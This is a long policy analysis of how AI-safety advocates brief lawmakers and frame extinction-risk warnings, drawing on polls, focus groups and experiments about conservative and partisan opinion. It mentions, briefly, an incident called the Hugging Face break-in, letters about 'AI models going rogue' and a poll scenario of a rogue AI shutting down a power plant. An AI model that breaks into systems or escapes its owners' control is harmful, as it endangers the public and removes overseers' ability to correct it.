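Four of his five harms could happen even if AI systems always obeyed their owners. This helps with audiences that doubt the risk of extinction, but a company could address some of his complaints without reducing the danger he considers most serious. For example, an AI tutor that taught Christian morals would remove one of his objections but would not be any easier to shut down.

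Miller judged the talk "pretty successful" because of the questions he got and the interest from conservative media, including an interview with Joe Allen for Bannon's show. He also challenged speakers, rather than just telling the audience what it wanted to hear. The Institute for Family Studies' *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* (2025) describes him berating Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, after another panel. Applause and interviews show that a message interests people who chose to attend a conference, but Miller named no member of Congress who changed position.

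His advice also conflicts with AE Studio's. In a reply to a critic, he wrote that he saw "zero prospect" of technical safety work slowing down reckless development, and that it often served to make companies look responsible. AE Studio mainly asked for public money for that kind of work. A Republican aide who met both could hear two sincere conservatives recommend nearly opposite policies, so advocates who are genuine conservatives still have to decide what to recommend.

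### Telling both parties about extinction

ControlAI, an advocacy group that wants a global ban on developing superintelligence, gives Democrats and Republicans the same warning, that superintelligence could cause human extinction. It reports briefing more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. lgonza and a co-writer, both from Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI, give a more useful breakdown. In about nine months, a team equivalent to 1.2 full-time employees met 18 members of Congress, as well as staff from more than 90 offices. That is about one office in six, but only about 3% of members themselves.

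ControlAI's larger figures include other countries. Writing for the group, Andrea (2026) gives a total of 279 lawmakers by March 2026, most of them outside the United States. Andrea also reports that constituents sent more than 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers. About 30,000 people sent them, an average of roughly five each.

The group's published lessons come from Britain. García Martínez, who leads its work with British parliamentarians, gave all 140 of her introductory briefings to members of the UK Parliament and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, or to their staff. Readers can easily miss this because the *Meeting Cheat Sheet*, a volunteer's guide to lobbying meetings in the United States, calls them "congressional briefings".

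An earlier post, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025), advises against simply asserting that AI could cause extinction. García Martínez instead shows lawmakers a 2023 statement, which Wasil helped draft, saying that reducing this risk should be a global priority. Its signatories include Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Amodei. Once lawmakers know that the warning comes from people who build the technology, they are more willing to hear the reasons for it.

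She keeps those reasons simple enough to repeat, because politicians have to defend their positions to constituents. For example, she says AI is "grown, not built", meaning that developers train a model on data instead of writing its behaviour line by line. After a parliamentarian interrupted her to ask what he could do about the problem, she also learned to suggest a next step early.

García Martínez found that a lawmaker's background, such as training in computer science or a child who worked in technology, usually mattered more than party, which she had expected to matter a great deal. She also ignored early advice from staff and members of Parliament that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". More than 100 parliamentarians had signed one by February 2026.

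Congress may not respond in the same way. All but 14 of the 140 British briefings reached a parliamentarian directly, while ControlAI's American meetings have mostly been with aides, who cannot take a public position for their member. The British statement also calls for binding regulation that the government had already promised, so a supporter could sign without going beyond official policy, whereas ControlAI asks members of Congress to support a global ban.

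In March 2026 a cross-party group of British MPs proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let a minister order the shutdown of AI systems or data centres in an emergency. By contrast, ControlAI's page on its work in Congress names no member who sponsored a bill, signed a letter or made a statement after a briefing. Some may have done so, because an office can act without crediting the people who briefed it.

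Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence is the closest match to ControlAI's request. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. He announced the proposal on 3 September, five days before Coxon's post, so the alarm after Coxon's resignation does not explain it. But Axios does not link the proposal to ControlAI either, and Sanders had his own long-standing objections to the industry. He also wants to halt data centre construction, which ControlAI says it does not support.

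Other advocates think opening with extinction is a mistake. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, acknowledges ControlAI's success with British politicians but argues that the idea of extinction leaves many people unable to act. It cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years while warnings about extinction increased. This does not show that the warnings caused the fall. Both sides could be right about different audiences, because lawmakers in a 45-minute briefing can ask questions, unlike voters who see a headline. Controlled tests of messages would settle the point better than either side's experience.

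### Is tailoring the message respectful or manipulative?

García Martínez opposes changing the message to please a party. She argues that an advocate who does so loses the chance to convince the listener of the real problem, and will lose the listener's trust when the inconsistency comes out. But she does choose examples she thinks will make sense to each person. AE Studio, which adapts its case for conservatives, warns against "feigning allegiance". Neither defends making false claims, but they disagree about how much an advocate can leave out or save for the end.

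The best argument for tailoring a briefing to its audience is that people have different reasons to care about the same danger. A Republican who worries about Chinese spies has good reason to want better security at AI companies, and an advocate who starts there respects what that person already values. Honesty does not require advocates to insist on their own favourite argument when another true argument matters more to the listener.

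Tailoring a message becomes manipulative when the listener would object to what the advocate held back. Suppose an aide persuades a senator to support a testing office by citing Chinese theft, then learns that the advocate saw the office as a first step towards pausing AI development. The aide would reasonably feel used, even if everything the advocate said in the meeting was true. A fair test is whether the advocate would be comfortable with the aide reading what the advocate told the other party's offices.

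AE Studio partly passes this test, since it published its pitch for anyone to read. But the post compares Trump favourably with Kamala Harris, whose comments on AI risk it calls "DEI-flavored", a reference to diversity programmes. A Democratic aide who read this might wonder whether the company sincerely wants to avoid partisanship, as it says it does.

Being completely direct has costs too. Wasil found that people working on AI safety in Washington discouraged one another from saying plainly what they believed. He thought this had slowed their work considerably, but he accepted that some of them would lose influence if they were fully open. An aide might stop listening at the word "extinction", for example. García Martínez's experience suggests that advocates may overestimate how often this happens, at least in Britain.

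Miller's sincerity in his talk is harder to judge. When a reader asked whether he really opposed atheism and transhumanism, he said he was an agnostic after decades as an atheist. He said he had no objection to modest genetic selection, but he did object to the kind of transhumanism that had turned into contempt for human beings as they are. His fear of superintelligence is clearly genuine. But he had told a mostly religious audience that developers were apostates to "our faith", and many listeners probably assumed he shared their faith.

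Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong user who had expected to approve of the talk, made a separate complaint about Miller's language about opponents. Sotala thought it demonised much of the AI safety community along with the industry, and would lead sympathetic listeners to discount the people who had worked hardest on the problem. Miller replied that regulation and treaties were not enough, and that moral stigma was his side's main form of social power.

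Stigma can work without majority support, for example by making talented people reluctant to join an AI company, but it is less useful for passing a law. Miller told his audience that AI industry lobbyists were trying to seduce the Trump administration into letting "our political enemies", meaning the developers, summon demons. He also contrasted conservative values with "Bay Area leftist" ones. A bill to halt superintelligence would need Democratic votes, especially once Democrats control both chambers. Miller's argument for taking extinction seriously also rests partly on estimates by AI safety experts, so persuading conservatives to distrust those experts would weaken his own evidence.

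### What would count as success?

Advocates know that a pleasant meeting is not necessarily a useful one. Wasil pointed out that congressional staff are supposed to be kind and will not tell a visitor that he wasted their time. García Martínez made the same observation about British politicians. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a first-hand account of lobbying Congress with the campaign group PauseAI, describes the meetings as hard to evaluate, although useful questions and some signs of engagement made them seem positive.

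These accounts have other problems besides politeness. Offices that accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more interested in it than those that ignore the email, and advocates whose meetings went badly have less reason to write about them. Several of the accounts also seek funding. Andrea's post invites donations, and lgonza's recommends further funding for ControlAI. lgonza and the co-writer disclosed their ties to the group and compared its British campaign with eight others, which is more than most advocates do. But they compared how fast each campaign gained supporters, which cannot show what the same politicians would have done without a briefing.

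The lack of a comparison group matters most in a year when concern was rising anyway. The 162 members whom Amram counted as taking catastrophic risk seriously make up about 30% of the next Congress. At that rate, a random sample of 90 offices would include about 27 concerned members even if nobody had briefed them. To show that its briefings had an effect, ControlAI would need to find a clearly higher share among the offices it visited and rule out that those offices were more concerned from the start.

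Offices were also hearing from others, so by the end of September an aide who had met a safety group in the spring would have had several newer reasons to act. Semafor reported that month that support was growing behind the scenes for a bipartisan Senate bill, while OpenAI was publicly calling for national safety rules. The same week, Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, proposed certifying new models and imposing criminal penalties on companies.

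Some of the acts that follow a briefing are much better evidence of its effect than others. An aide risks almost nothing by introducing an advocate to a colleague. A member risks more by making a public statement, because voters and rivals can quote it. Lieu took that step early, and according to lgonza he was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction risk when ControlAI began its British campaign. The *Meeting Cheat Sheet* recommends that volunteers first ask an office to request a classified briefing, which is a modest goal but easy to check. Schumer made such a request in September, but this came after the insiders' warnings, and no account credits a volunteer.

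A letter is stronger evidence of a briefing's influence if it includes a question that the advocates supplied. Hawley's letter to OpenAI does not meet that standard. In the passages that LaCasse quotes, Hawley demanded details of the Hugging Face attack and other cases of "AI models going rogue", and those events are enough to explain the letter without a briefing.

Sponsoring a bill is stronger evidence that a briefing influenced a member than signing a letter is, especially if the bill contains language from the advocates' draft or the member's party leaders oppose it. A Republican who had never mentioned AI risk but cosponsored a mandatory testing bill soon after a briefing would be a convincing case. Votes matter most for the law but are the least useful for judging briefings, because Congress has held few votes on AI and those were nearly unanimous.

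Advocates could get better evidence about the effect of briefings without holding many more meetings. A group that plans to approach 200 offices could choose at random which 100 to invite first, then compare the public statements and cosponsorships of the two halves six months later. It would have to count every office it invited, including those that declined, because leaving them out would reintroduce self-selection. The group would invite the other 100 afterwards, so the main drawback would be the delay.

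## Does framing change how conservatives receive warnings about AI?

In a few focus groups in the summer of 2026, conservatives were unmoved by AI executives' warnings of catastrophe but took the danger more seriously after hearing about a real incident. This is the most direct evidence of how framing affects conservatives, but it comes from few people. The larger studies either did not measure persuasion or tested messages about jobs instead of catastrophic AI risk. None of them included members of Congress or their staff.

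### Executives' warnings and a real incident

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of dial tests, focus groups in which participants turn a dial to rate a message moment by moment. The opinion research company held them on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

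The researchers expected people to consider a catastrophe only after hearing about problems they already recognised. Their message began with present harms, such as lost jobs and damage to children, then described future dangers and ended with six remedies. The Energy Department would test AI systems, and companies would have to report worrying incidents and install a kill switch. The government would tighten controls on chip exports, states could pass AI safety laws if Congress did nothing, and citizens would get more say over data centres.

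In the first round, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Between the rounds, the full story of the Hugging Face break-in became public, and Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the incident. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and writes that people stopped seeing the future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

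There are at least two possible reasons for the change. Conservatives may distrust AI executives, in which case removing them from the script would have helped whatever replaced them. Or conservatives may want evidence that something has already gone wrong, in which case keeping the executives would have done no harm if the script had also included the incident. Engagious removed the executives and added the incident at the same time, so its tests cannot separate the two explanations. Separating them would require four versions of the script: one with the executives, one with the incident, one with both and one with neither.

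Engagious made other changes between the rounds. In the second script, it acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and participants responded by bringing up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. It also dropped the argument that AI makes people dumber, which had failed because users didn't think this was happening to them, and argued instead that AI is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have made the rest of the message more believable. Engagious does not report the number of participants or their dial scores, so readers cannot tell how large the effect was or how easily a few talkative people could have produced it. It also does not say who paid for the work.

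Even so, distrust of the companies may be part of the explanation. Republicans in Congress reacted to the September warnings in much the same way, and Raw Story described them scoffing at what they saw as a money grab. But the break-in was already public by then, so a real incident evidently does not remove the suspicion for everyone.

The finding about policy may be more useful to advocates. In the first round, participants supported all six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. In both rounds, conservatives were more open to particular measures than to "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals also doubted that government could enforce the rules, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" An advocate may therefore be able to win a conservative's support for mandatory incident reports without first persuading them that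 AI could cause extinction. However, it is easy for a focus group participant to approve of six measures after hearing a list of harms, and some of the measures, such as more local control over data centres, have little to do with catastrophe.

Conservatives were more worried than liberals that China would get advanced chips and use them against the United States. Some conservative men also feared that American rules would leave China unrestricted, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. China hawks in Congress could take the same position.

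Engagious also tested an opposing script and found it weak. Participants did not believe its promises about longer lives, food production and the economy, or its claim that AI would solve its own energy problem. Republican members of Congress more often use other arguments, such as Cruz's and Issa's about the cost of regulation and the race with China. A script built on those themes might have done better with conservatives.

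### Jobs, children and extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared the themes themselves in a larger study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025, using 18 short messages, three each on children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final). Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. The researchers wanted to learn which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

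Jobs came first. Children also did very well, and the three messages about children scored similarly. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of six. The messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly overall but appealed to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Their appeal to Trump voters is the study's most specific finding about the right, and it fits many congressional Republicans' preference for treating powerful models as a security problem.

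The method makes respondents choose between messages, so they cannot call everything important. But one message always comes last, even if respondents find them all convincing. The method also measures which message people prefer, and an unpopular message can still change someone's mind. The scores for existential risk therefore do not show that such warnings put conservatives off or fail to persuade them.

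A high score does not guarantee action either. Jobs were the strongest theme that Trippenbach and colleagues found. People in focus groups cared deeply about their jobs, but they rarely connected the threat to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

The paper is a plan for mobilising the public on AI risk, so three of the researchers' employers, the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, had an interest in the result. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that they took these ideas from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that the ideas apply to AI.

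They also discuss a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which affected public opinion although it was about nuclear war, a threat to civilisation. They reply that nuclear war was not abstract, because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions of people remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If they are right, existential risk may have been a weak theme in October 2025 partly because of timing. The break-in at Hugging Face was nothing like Hiroshima, but it gave people a real event to picture, and Engagious' second round suggests that this helped.

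The Institute for Family Studies survey offers another reason to think that the obstacle is plausibility. Toscano and Stone asked voters which harms should bring an AI company major fines or penalties. They found that 70% would penalise a company whose AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% would penalise one whose AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant. Only 43% would penalise one whose AI gave a student the wrong study help. Voters in the five Republican states that the institute studied were often keener on penalties than voters nationally, particularly for the suicide, the power plant and help with a terrorist attack. The questions asked people to assume that the harm had already happened, and on that assumption a rogue AI seemed about as serious to them as a chatbot that had harmed a child.

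The length of a warning may matter too. Trippenbach and colleagues tested only short messages, which leave little room to explain why extinction is possible. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on people who heard the case in person at Harvard University. Among those with little prior knowledge, 60% raised their estimate of the risk afterwards and nobody lowered it. But the audience had chosen to come, and 96% of those who answered both before and after agreed to some degree that AI risk should be a global priority, compared with about 40% in an earlier survey of Harvard undergraduates. Sceptical Republicans are unlikely to attend such an event, so the result is better evidence of how a full explanation affects willing listeners than of how it affects conservatives.

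Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to keep catastrophe in mind. They hope that anger about chatbots and children will lead to mandatory tests, independent audits and liability, which would also reduce larger dangers, but they concede that it might instead lead to parental controls and content warnings. The defeat of the state-law moratorium partly illustrates their strategy. Concern for children helped win over conservatives who had shown little interest in loss of control, but the victory preserved existing state laws and created no tests of frontier models.

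### An experiment on narratives and petitions

Unlike the studies by Engagious and by Trippenbach and colleagues, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) had a comparison group that received no message, which showed what people thought without one. The researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, including 3,979 Americans, between 10 October and 4 November 2024. They registered their plan in advance, and the Italian province of Bolzano funded the work.

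Participants were randomly assigned to read one of three statements by an invented politician, or no statement. In the optimistic statement, the politician promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote AI. In the pessimistic one, the politician warned of worse working conditions and fewer jobs, and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement combined the two. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and whether they themselves would sign a Change.org petition that took an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced line.

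Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign one of the petitions. The statements changed these figures as follows.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | down 2.6 points | down 3 points |
| Balanced | up 4 points | down 3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | up 6.7 points | no significant change |

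Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI makes people less willing to act. The details are less discouraging for safety advocates. The warning about jobs made people want more intervention from politicians without making them less willing to sign a petition, although it did not make them more willing to act either. The balanced statement reduced signatures, but almost all of the drop was for the optimistic petition. Only the optimistic statement significantly reduced support for the pessimistic petition, by 2.3 points. Only about 3% of the whole sample actually signed a petition.

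The effects did not differ significantly by political ideology. This is the best evidence so far that conservatives react to a warning about AI much as other people do, but it has two large gaps. The statements were about work and the economy, so the study did not test how conservatives would respond to a warning about loss of control. The invented politician also had no party, whereas Republicans would usually know whether a real warning came from Hawley or from Sanders.

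When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later, people who had read different statements also no longer differed in the policies they wanted. Trump had won the presidential election and the German government had fallen in the meantime, which may have weakened the effect of a few paragraphs read in the autumn. Advocates would probably have to repeat the message to change minds, but nobody has tested whether repetition works for messages about AI.

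### How much the wording of a poll matters

Pollsters can also vary the wording of a policy question instead of giving people a message to read first. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, which polls the public on AI and its risks, surveyed 1,007 likely voters through online opt-in panels on 10 and 11 June. It asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78%, and oversight had more support than the alternative with every wording.

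This range reflects differences in policy as well as framing. At the top, voters chose between mandatory safety and security standards and no regulation. At the bottom, they said whether they supported federal national-security testing of the most capable models, and the question offered no unpopular alternative. A voter could sincerely want the standards but not the testing.

The institute's questions on data centres allow a cleaner comparison because they kept one option the same. 57% of voters preferred banning data centres from their area to having one with no rules for its AI, but support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative was a data centre with guardrails. Support for a strict measure can therefore depend heavily on the alternative, and a politician who offers voters only a ban or no rules will find more support for the ban than one who adds a middle option.

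The results by party are more surprising, because they do not support the common advice to sell AI safety to Republicans as national security.

| Question | All voters | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards, rather than no regulation | 78% | 82% | 77% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 72% | 72% |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 64% | 66% |
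| Standards led by government, rather than companies | 62% | 67% | 61% |
| National-security testing by the federal government | 59% | 56% | 65% |

Republicans supported national-security testing more than Democrats did, but no more than they supported a formal review, and slightly less than they supported mandatory safety testing. The parties differ on national-security testing mainly because Democrats support it less than the other two proposals. If the wording is the reason, framing testing as a security measure may lose Democratic support without gaining much from Republicans, which matters for any bill that needs votes from both parties.

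The sample, which included about 339 Republicans, is too small to settle the question. With a similar number of Democrats, and allowing for the institute's weighting, a gap between the parties would need to be about ten points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The nine-point gap on national-security testing is just under that. The largest gap, on export controls, was 11 points, with 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats in favour. A better test would randomly split a Republican sample in half and ask both halves about the same testing bill, described to one half as a safety measure and to the other as a security measure.

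Pollsters have also tested the strongest conservative objection, that stricter rules might let China overtake the United States in AI. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reported on a survey of 2,702 registered voters that Change Research conducted from 3 to 7 April. A majority preferred stricter rules even when told of this risk. But most Republicans could still disagree with that majority, and people who accept the trade-off in a single question may be less willing to accept it after weeks of advertisements about China.

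The public does not seem to share some Republican politicians' objection to the word "safety". In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) asked 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans why companies should adjust what their AI systems produce. In both countries, people gave the strongest support to accuracy and safety, and were more cautious about correcting bias or promoting a vision of a better society. People evidently distinguish safety from the fairness work that Cruz objected to at the AI Safety Institute. However, the questions were about the content of AI systems' answers, and someone who wants a chatbot to refuse to give bomb-making instructions may not have thought about loss of control.

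### Party cues and messengers

AE Studio's staff believed that genuine conservatives would be the best people to brief Republicans, and Engagious' first round suggests that AI executives are among the worst. Neither tested the same words from different speakers. The Institute for Family Studies' comparison of public statements didn't either. Toscano and Stone removed the speakers' names, so the voters who preferred Pope Leo's and Hawley's statements to Andreessen's were responding only to the words.

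Responses to the anonymous statements show that voters distinguish between kinds of optimism. An extract from Altman about faster scientific progress drew 38% agreement and 18% disagreement, while one from Sacks about cutting red tape so that American companies can win drew 35% and 21%. Voters split almost evenly on Andreessen's statement that developing AI is a moral obligation, with 32% agreeing and 31% disagreeing. Altman's statement might have been less popular with his name attached, at least among conservatives like those in Engagious' first round.

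No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to hear a Republican or Democratic leader's position on AI and then measured whether their own opinion changed. Several studies come close:

- Toscano and Stone's experiment with candidates measured how a position on AI affects support for a politician. A party cue works in the opposite direction, from the politician to the voter's opinion.
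- Demand Progress (2025), a progressive group, told Democratic voters that Trump and some Republicans were behind a bill to stop states from regulating AI. About seven in ten said their leaders should oppose it. Nobody received the question without Trump's name, so his influence on the answers is unknown, and the poll did not put the question to Republicans.
- Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, registered a trial of 600 to 800 people that asks some of them to reflect on their economic or cultural identity before they give their views on AI policy. It does not include a party cue, and Wang has not posted results.

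Research on other subjects gives some idea of what such an experiment might find. In *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, Tappin and Hewitt (2021) wrote that perhaps hundreds of survey experiments have shown party cues influencing opinions on policy. The effects may be weaker outside the laboratory. PoliSciData, a site that summarises political science research, describes a study in which 12,177 Americans read real news articles with the party cues left in or taken out. The cues mostly had modest effects, smaller than in many earlier experiments with simplified text. Berry's master's thesis at Oxford covered a closer subject, the regulation of online speech. Berry showed participants fictional tweets attributed to politicians and found no consistent effect on partisan views.

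*Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* (August 2026) reports an experiment in which some participants read misinformation about a new vaccine, and some of those then read a correction from either Democratic or Republican leaders. The misinformation made Democrats and Republicans see the vaccine as more harmful, by about the same amount. The correction reduced the perceived harm only when it came from leaders of the reader's own party, and this effect was also similar in both parties.

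By analogy, a Republican who believes that catastrophic AI risk is a hoax might listen to Hawley or Moran but ignore the same message from Schumer. The analogy is imperfect, though. A correction about a vaccine can be based on completed trials, whereas an AI warning is partly a forecast. The correction in the experiment was also meant to make people less afraid, while AI safety advocates want them to be more afraid. And vaccines had become a partisan subject years before the experiment, so people may have already learned whom to trust about them.

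Many voters have not yet linked AI to a party in the same way. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 24% said she would have done about the same, the largest such share for any policy in the survey. Among both Democrats and Republicans, the share was 22%. Because many voters do not know which side their party is on, a strong cue could still have a large effect.

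Trump's "hoax" post of 14 September was such a cue. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters, began the next day. Among Republicans, 73% put safety ahead of innovation in AI and 18% did the reverse. While 77% approved of Trump's performance as president, only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy, with 18% disapproving and 42% unsure. Not all Republicans had adopted his priorities by then, but some would not have seen the posts yet. Without the same question from a week earlier, the poll also cannot show whether the cue had already changed anyone's views. Trump would have the best chance of winning over the large group who were unsure.

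Another comparison from that week is less informative. Stan (2026), in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*, compared Trump's claim that the backlash against AI was a Democratic hoax with polling in which 47% of Republicans opposed data centres. The polling is good evidence that the backlash is not only Democratic, but people can oppose a data centre because of its noise or its effect on their electricity bill and still agree with Trump that AI will not destroy humanity.

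Longer trends are consistent with party cues shaping opinion but do not prove it. *Support for AI Development* (2024), which tracks opinion with daily surveys, found that average Republican support for developing AI rose above Democratic support in December 2024, just after Trump's election, and stayed there. The paper suggests that people may be more comfortable with a powerful new technology when their own party is in power. According to The Washington Times (2026), the Axios Harris poll found that the parties viewed AI companies about equally in 2024, but two years later Democrats had almost no favourable view of them, while Republicans' views had improved. Voters could have been following their leaders or reacting to what the companies did, since several technology executives publicly supported Trump during that period.

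Even Trump's influence may have limits on this subject. Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* reports three survey experiments in which people became significantly less likely to follow their party's position after learning that lobbying by interest groups and donors had shaped it. Conservatives who already distrust big technology companies might discount Trump's opposition to AI rules if they heard the reports that Sacks and other technology leaders talked him out of signing his testing order in May. Safety advocates would face the same problem if their opponents could show that wealthy donors were behind a Republican's warning.

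### From voters to members of Congress

The closest evidence on lawmakers comes from state legislatures. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails told a story about AI, some gave expert information, and others only described the organisation. The emails also emphasised either economic competition or ethics. Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by counting who clicked on links to further material and who registered for or attended a webinar. Stories drew as much engagement as expert information, and the ethical frame drew as much as the economic one.

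These results support advocates who bring a simple story to a meeting, but clicking on a link shows interest rather than agreement. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* also dates the experiment to late 2021. ChatGPT did not exist yet, and an aide who received such an email had little idea what position the party would take on AI, if any.

AI policy in the states became more partisan afterwards, and *How new issues become polarized* traces how early cooperation there weakened. Legislators from both parties could work together while it was unclear which party AI belonged to and they could defer to neutral experts. Those opportunities narrowed as AI became tied to issues that one party already owned, lobbying became better organised, and the debate moved from mild measures to tougher ones. This suggests a risk in tailoring a message to one party. Presenting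 AI as a conservative cause, such as border security, might win over some Republicans but also lead Democrats to see it as the other party's issue.

Members of Congress also have much more to consider than focus group participants. A conservative voter who hears about Hugging Face for the first time can be horrified and approve of a kill switch a few minutes later. A Republican member has to think about Trump, party leaders, donors and a possible primary opponent, and had probably heard the story many times by late September. Kennedy's kill-switch bill resembled one of the measures that Engagious' conservatives had accepted, but it failed in the Senate because a member of his own party objected.

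The reaction in Congress that month partly fits the focus groups. Members showed little alarm when the break-in became public, and reacted more strongly after Coxon and other insiders warned of extinction. Most of the members calling for urgent action were Democrats, just as it was liberals in Engagious' first round who found warnings from inside the industry convincing. However, Coxon was not an executive with a company to promote, and Democrats also had political reasons to be alarmed by something Trump dismissed.

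Congressional aides would be easier to test than members, since they already answer anonymous surveys. A survey like Capitol Pulse could give half of its Republican respondents an executive's warning and the other half an account of the Hugging Face incident, then ask both about the same testing bill. The survey would need far more respondents than usual. With 60 Republican aides, the two halves would have to differ by about 25 percentage points for the result to be statistically significant.

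## Why has voters' support for AI rules not become law?

Most Republican voters want more regulation of AI, but most Republican members of Congress have shown little interest in passing it. Trump and Republican leaders could hold back AI bills at little political risk, because voters who wanted rules usually cared more about something else. Campaign money probably mattered less than you might expect from the amounts spent. Supporters of regulation spent more than the AI industry did on the 2026 congressional races, and Congress had already failed to act before either side set up its main campaign spending committees.

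### What Republican voters want

The best evidence that support for AI regulation is growing comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a university survey that put the same questions to mostly the same people twice. The share of Republicans who said the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 53% in February and March to 58% in June and July. Among Democrats, it rose from 77% to 80%.

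Each round included only about 510 Republicans, so their five-point rise could be chance, but the level of support is more certain. In the summer, only 9% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats thought the government had done too much. The main difference between the parties was that 31% of Republicans said it had done about the right amount, compared with 12% of Democrats.

Republicans and Democrats are about equally worried about AI. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), an online survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025, found that 47% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats considered AI very or extremely risky for society. The University of Wisconsin–Madison and several foundations funded the survey. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* also found the parties equally concerned, but with different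 views on regulation. Across both parties, 47% had little or no trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively, and 44% had some or a lot. Worried voters who doubt that the government can regulate AI effectively may not press it to do so.

A Democratic and a Republican polling firm surveyed 1,002 registered voters for Fox News in May 2026. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats thought AI regulation should put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. But 54% of all voters gave the technology industry a great deal of responsibility for dealing with AI, slightly more than the 51% who gave the federal government that much. Some of the Republicans who put protection first may have wanted companies to provide it without a new federal law.

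Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 86% of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% opposed the requirement. Even if every opponent had been a Republican, they would have been a minority of the party. The poll also found that 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

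Republican lawmakers appear more positive about AI than Republicans in the general public. Mathur classed nearly 70% of the Republican members she studied as positive about AI and fewer than 15% as critical. In Annenberg's summer survey, 22% of Republicans expected AI's effect on the country over the next ten years to be positive and 36% expected a negative effect. The comparison is rough because Mathur counted support for deregulation as a positive view of AI, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

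Republican members and voters differ less on whether government should have any role. None of the Republican members Mathur interviewed opposed all regulation, and Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* reported that only 13% of people who voted for Trump in 2024 wanted the federal government to stay out. About three-quarters wanted either strict regulations or broad principles that companies would work out for themselves. A member who supports broad principles and no new duties could fairly claim to agree with some of these voters.

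Groups that campaign for regulation have found similar support. One of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), had the polling firm Morning Consult survey 750 Republican voters in May. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 71% wanted the law to require independent security testing of the most advanced systems, 17% preferred voluntary testing by companies, and 12% wanted no testing standards.

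The order of the questions may have raised this support, because respondents had already read that Trump was considering government tests and had called for some safeguards. But the AI Policy Institute found almost the same Republican support for mandatory testing (72%) a month later. Another question in the ARI poll is much less useful because it offered only a safety review like the one for new medicines, government approval before release, or neither. The 91% who chose one of the first two could not pick a lighter rule.

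### Where the parties' voters disagree

Republicans and Democrats have moved apart in their opinions of AI companies. Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* reports that OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher two years later. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also grew. 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had improved in the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats.

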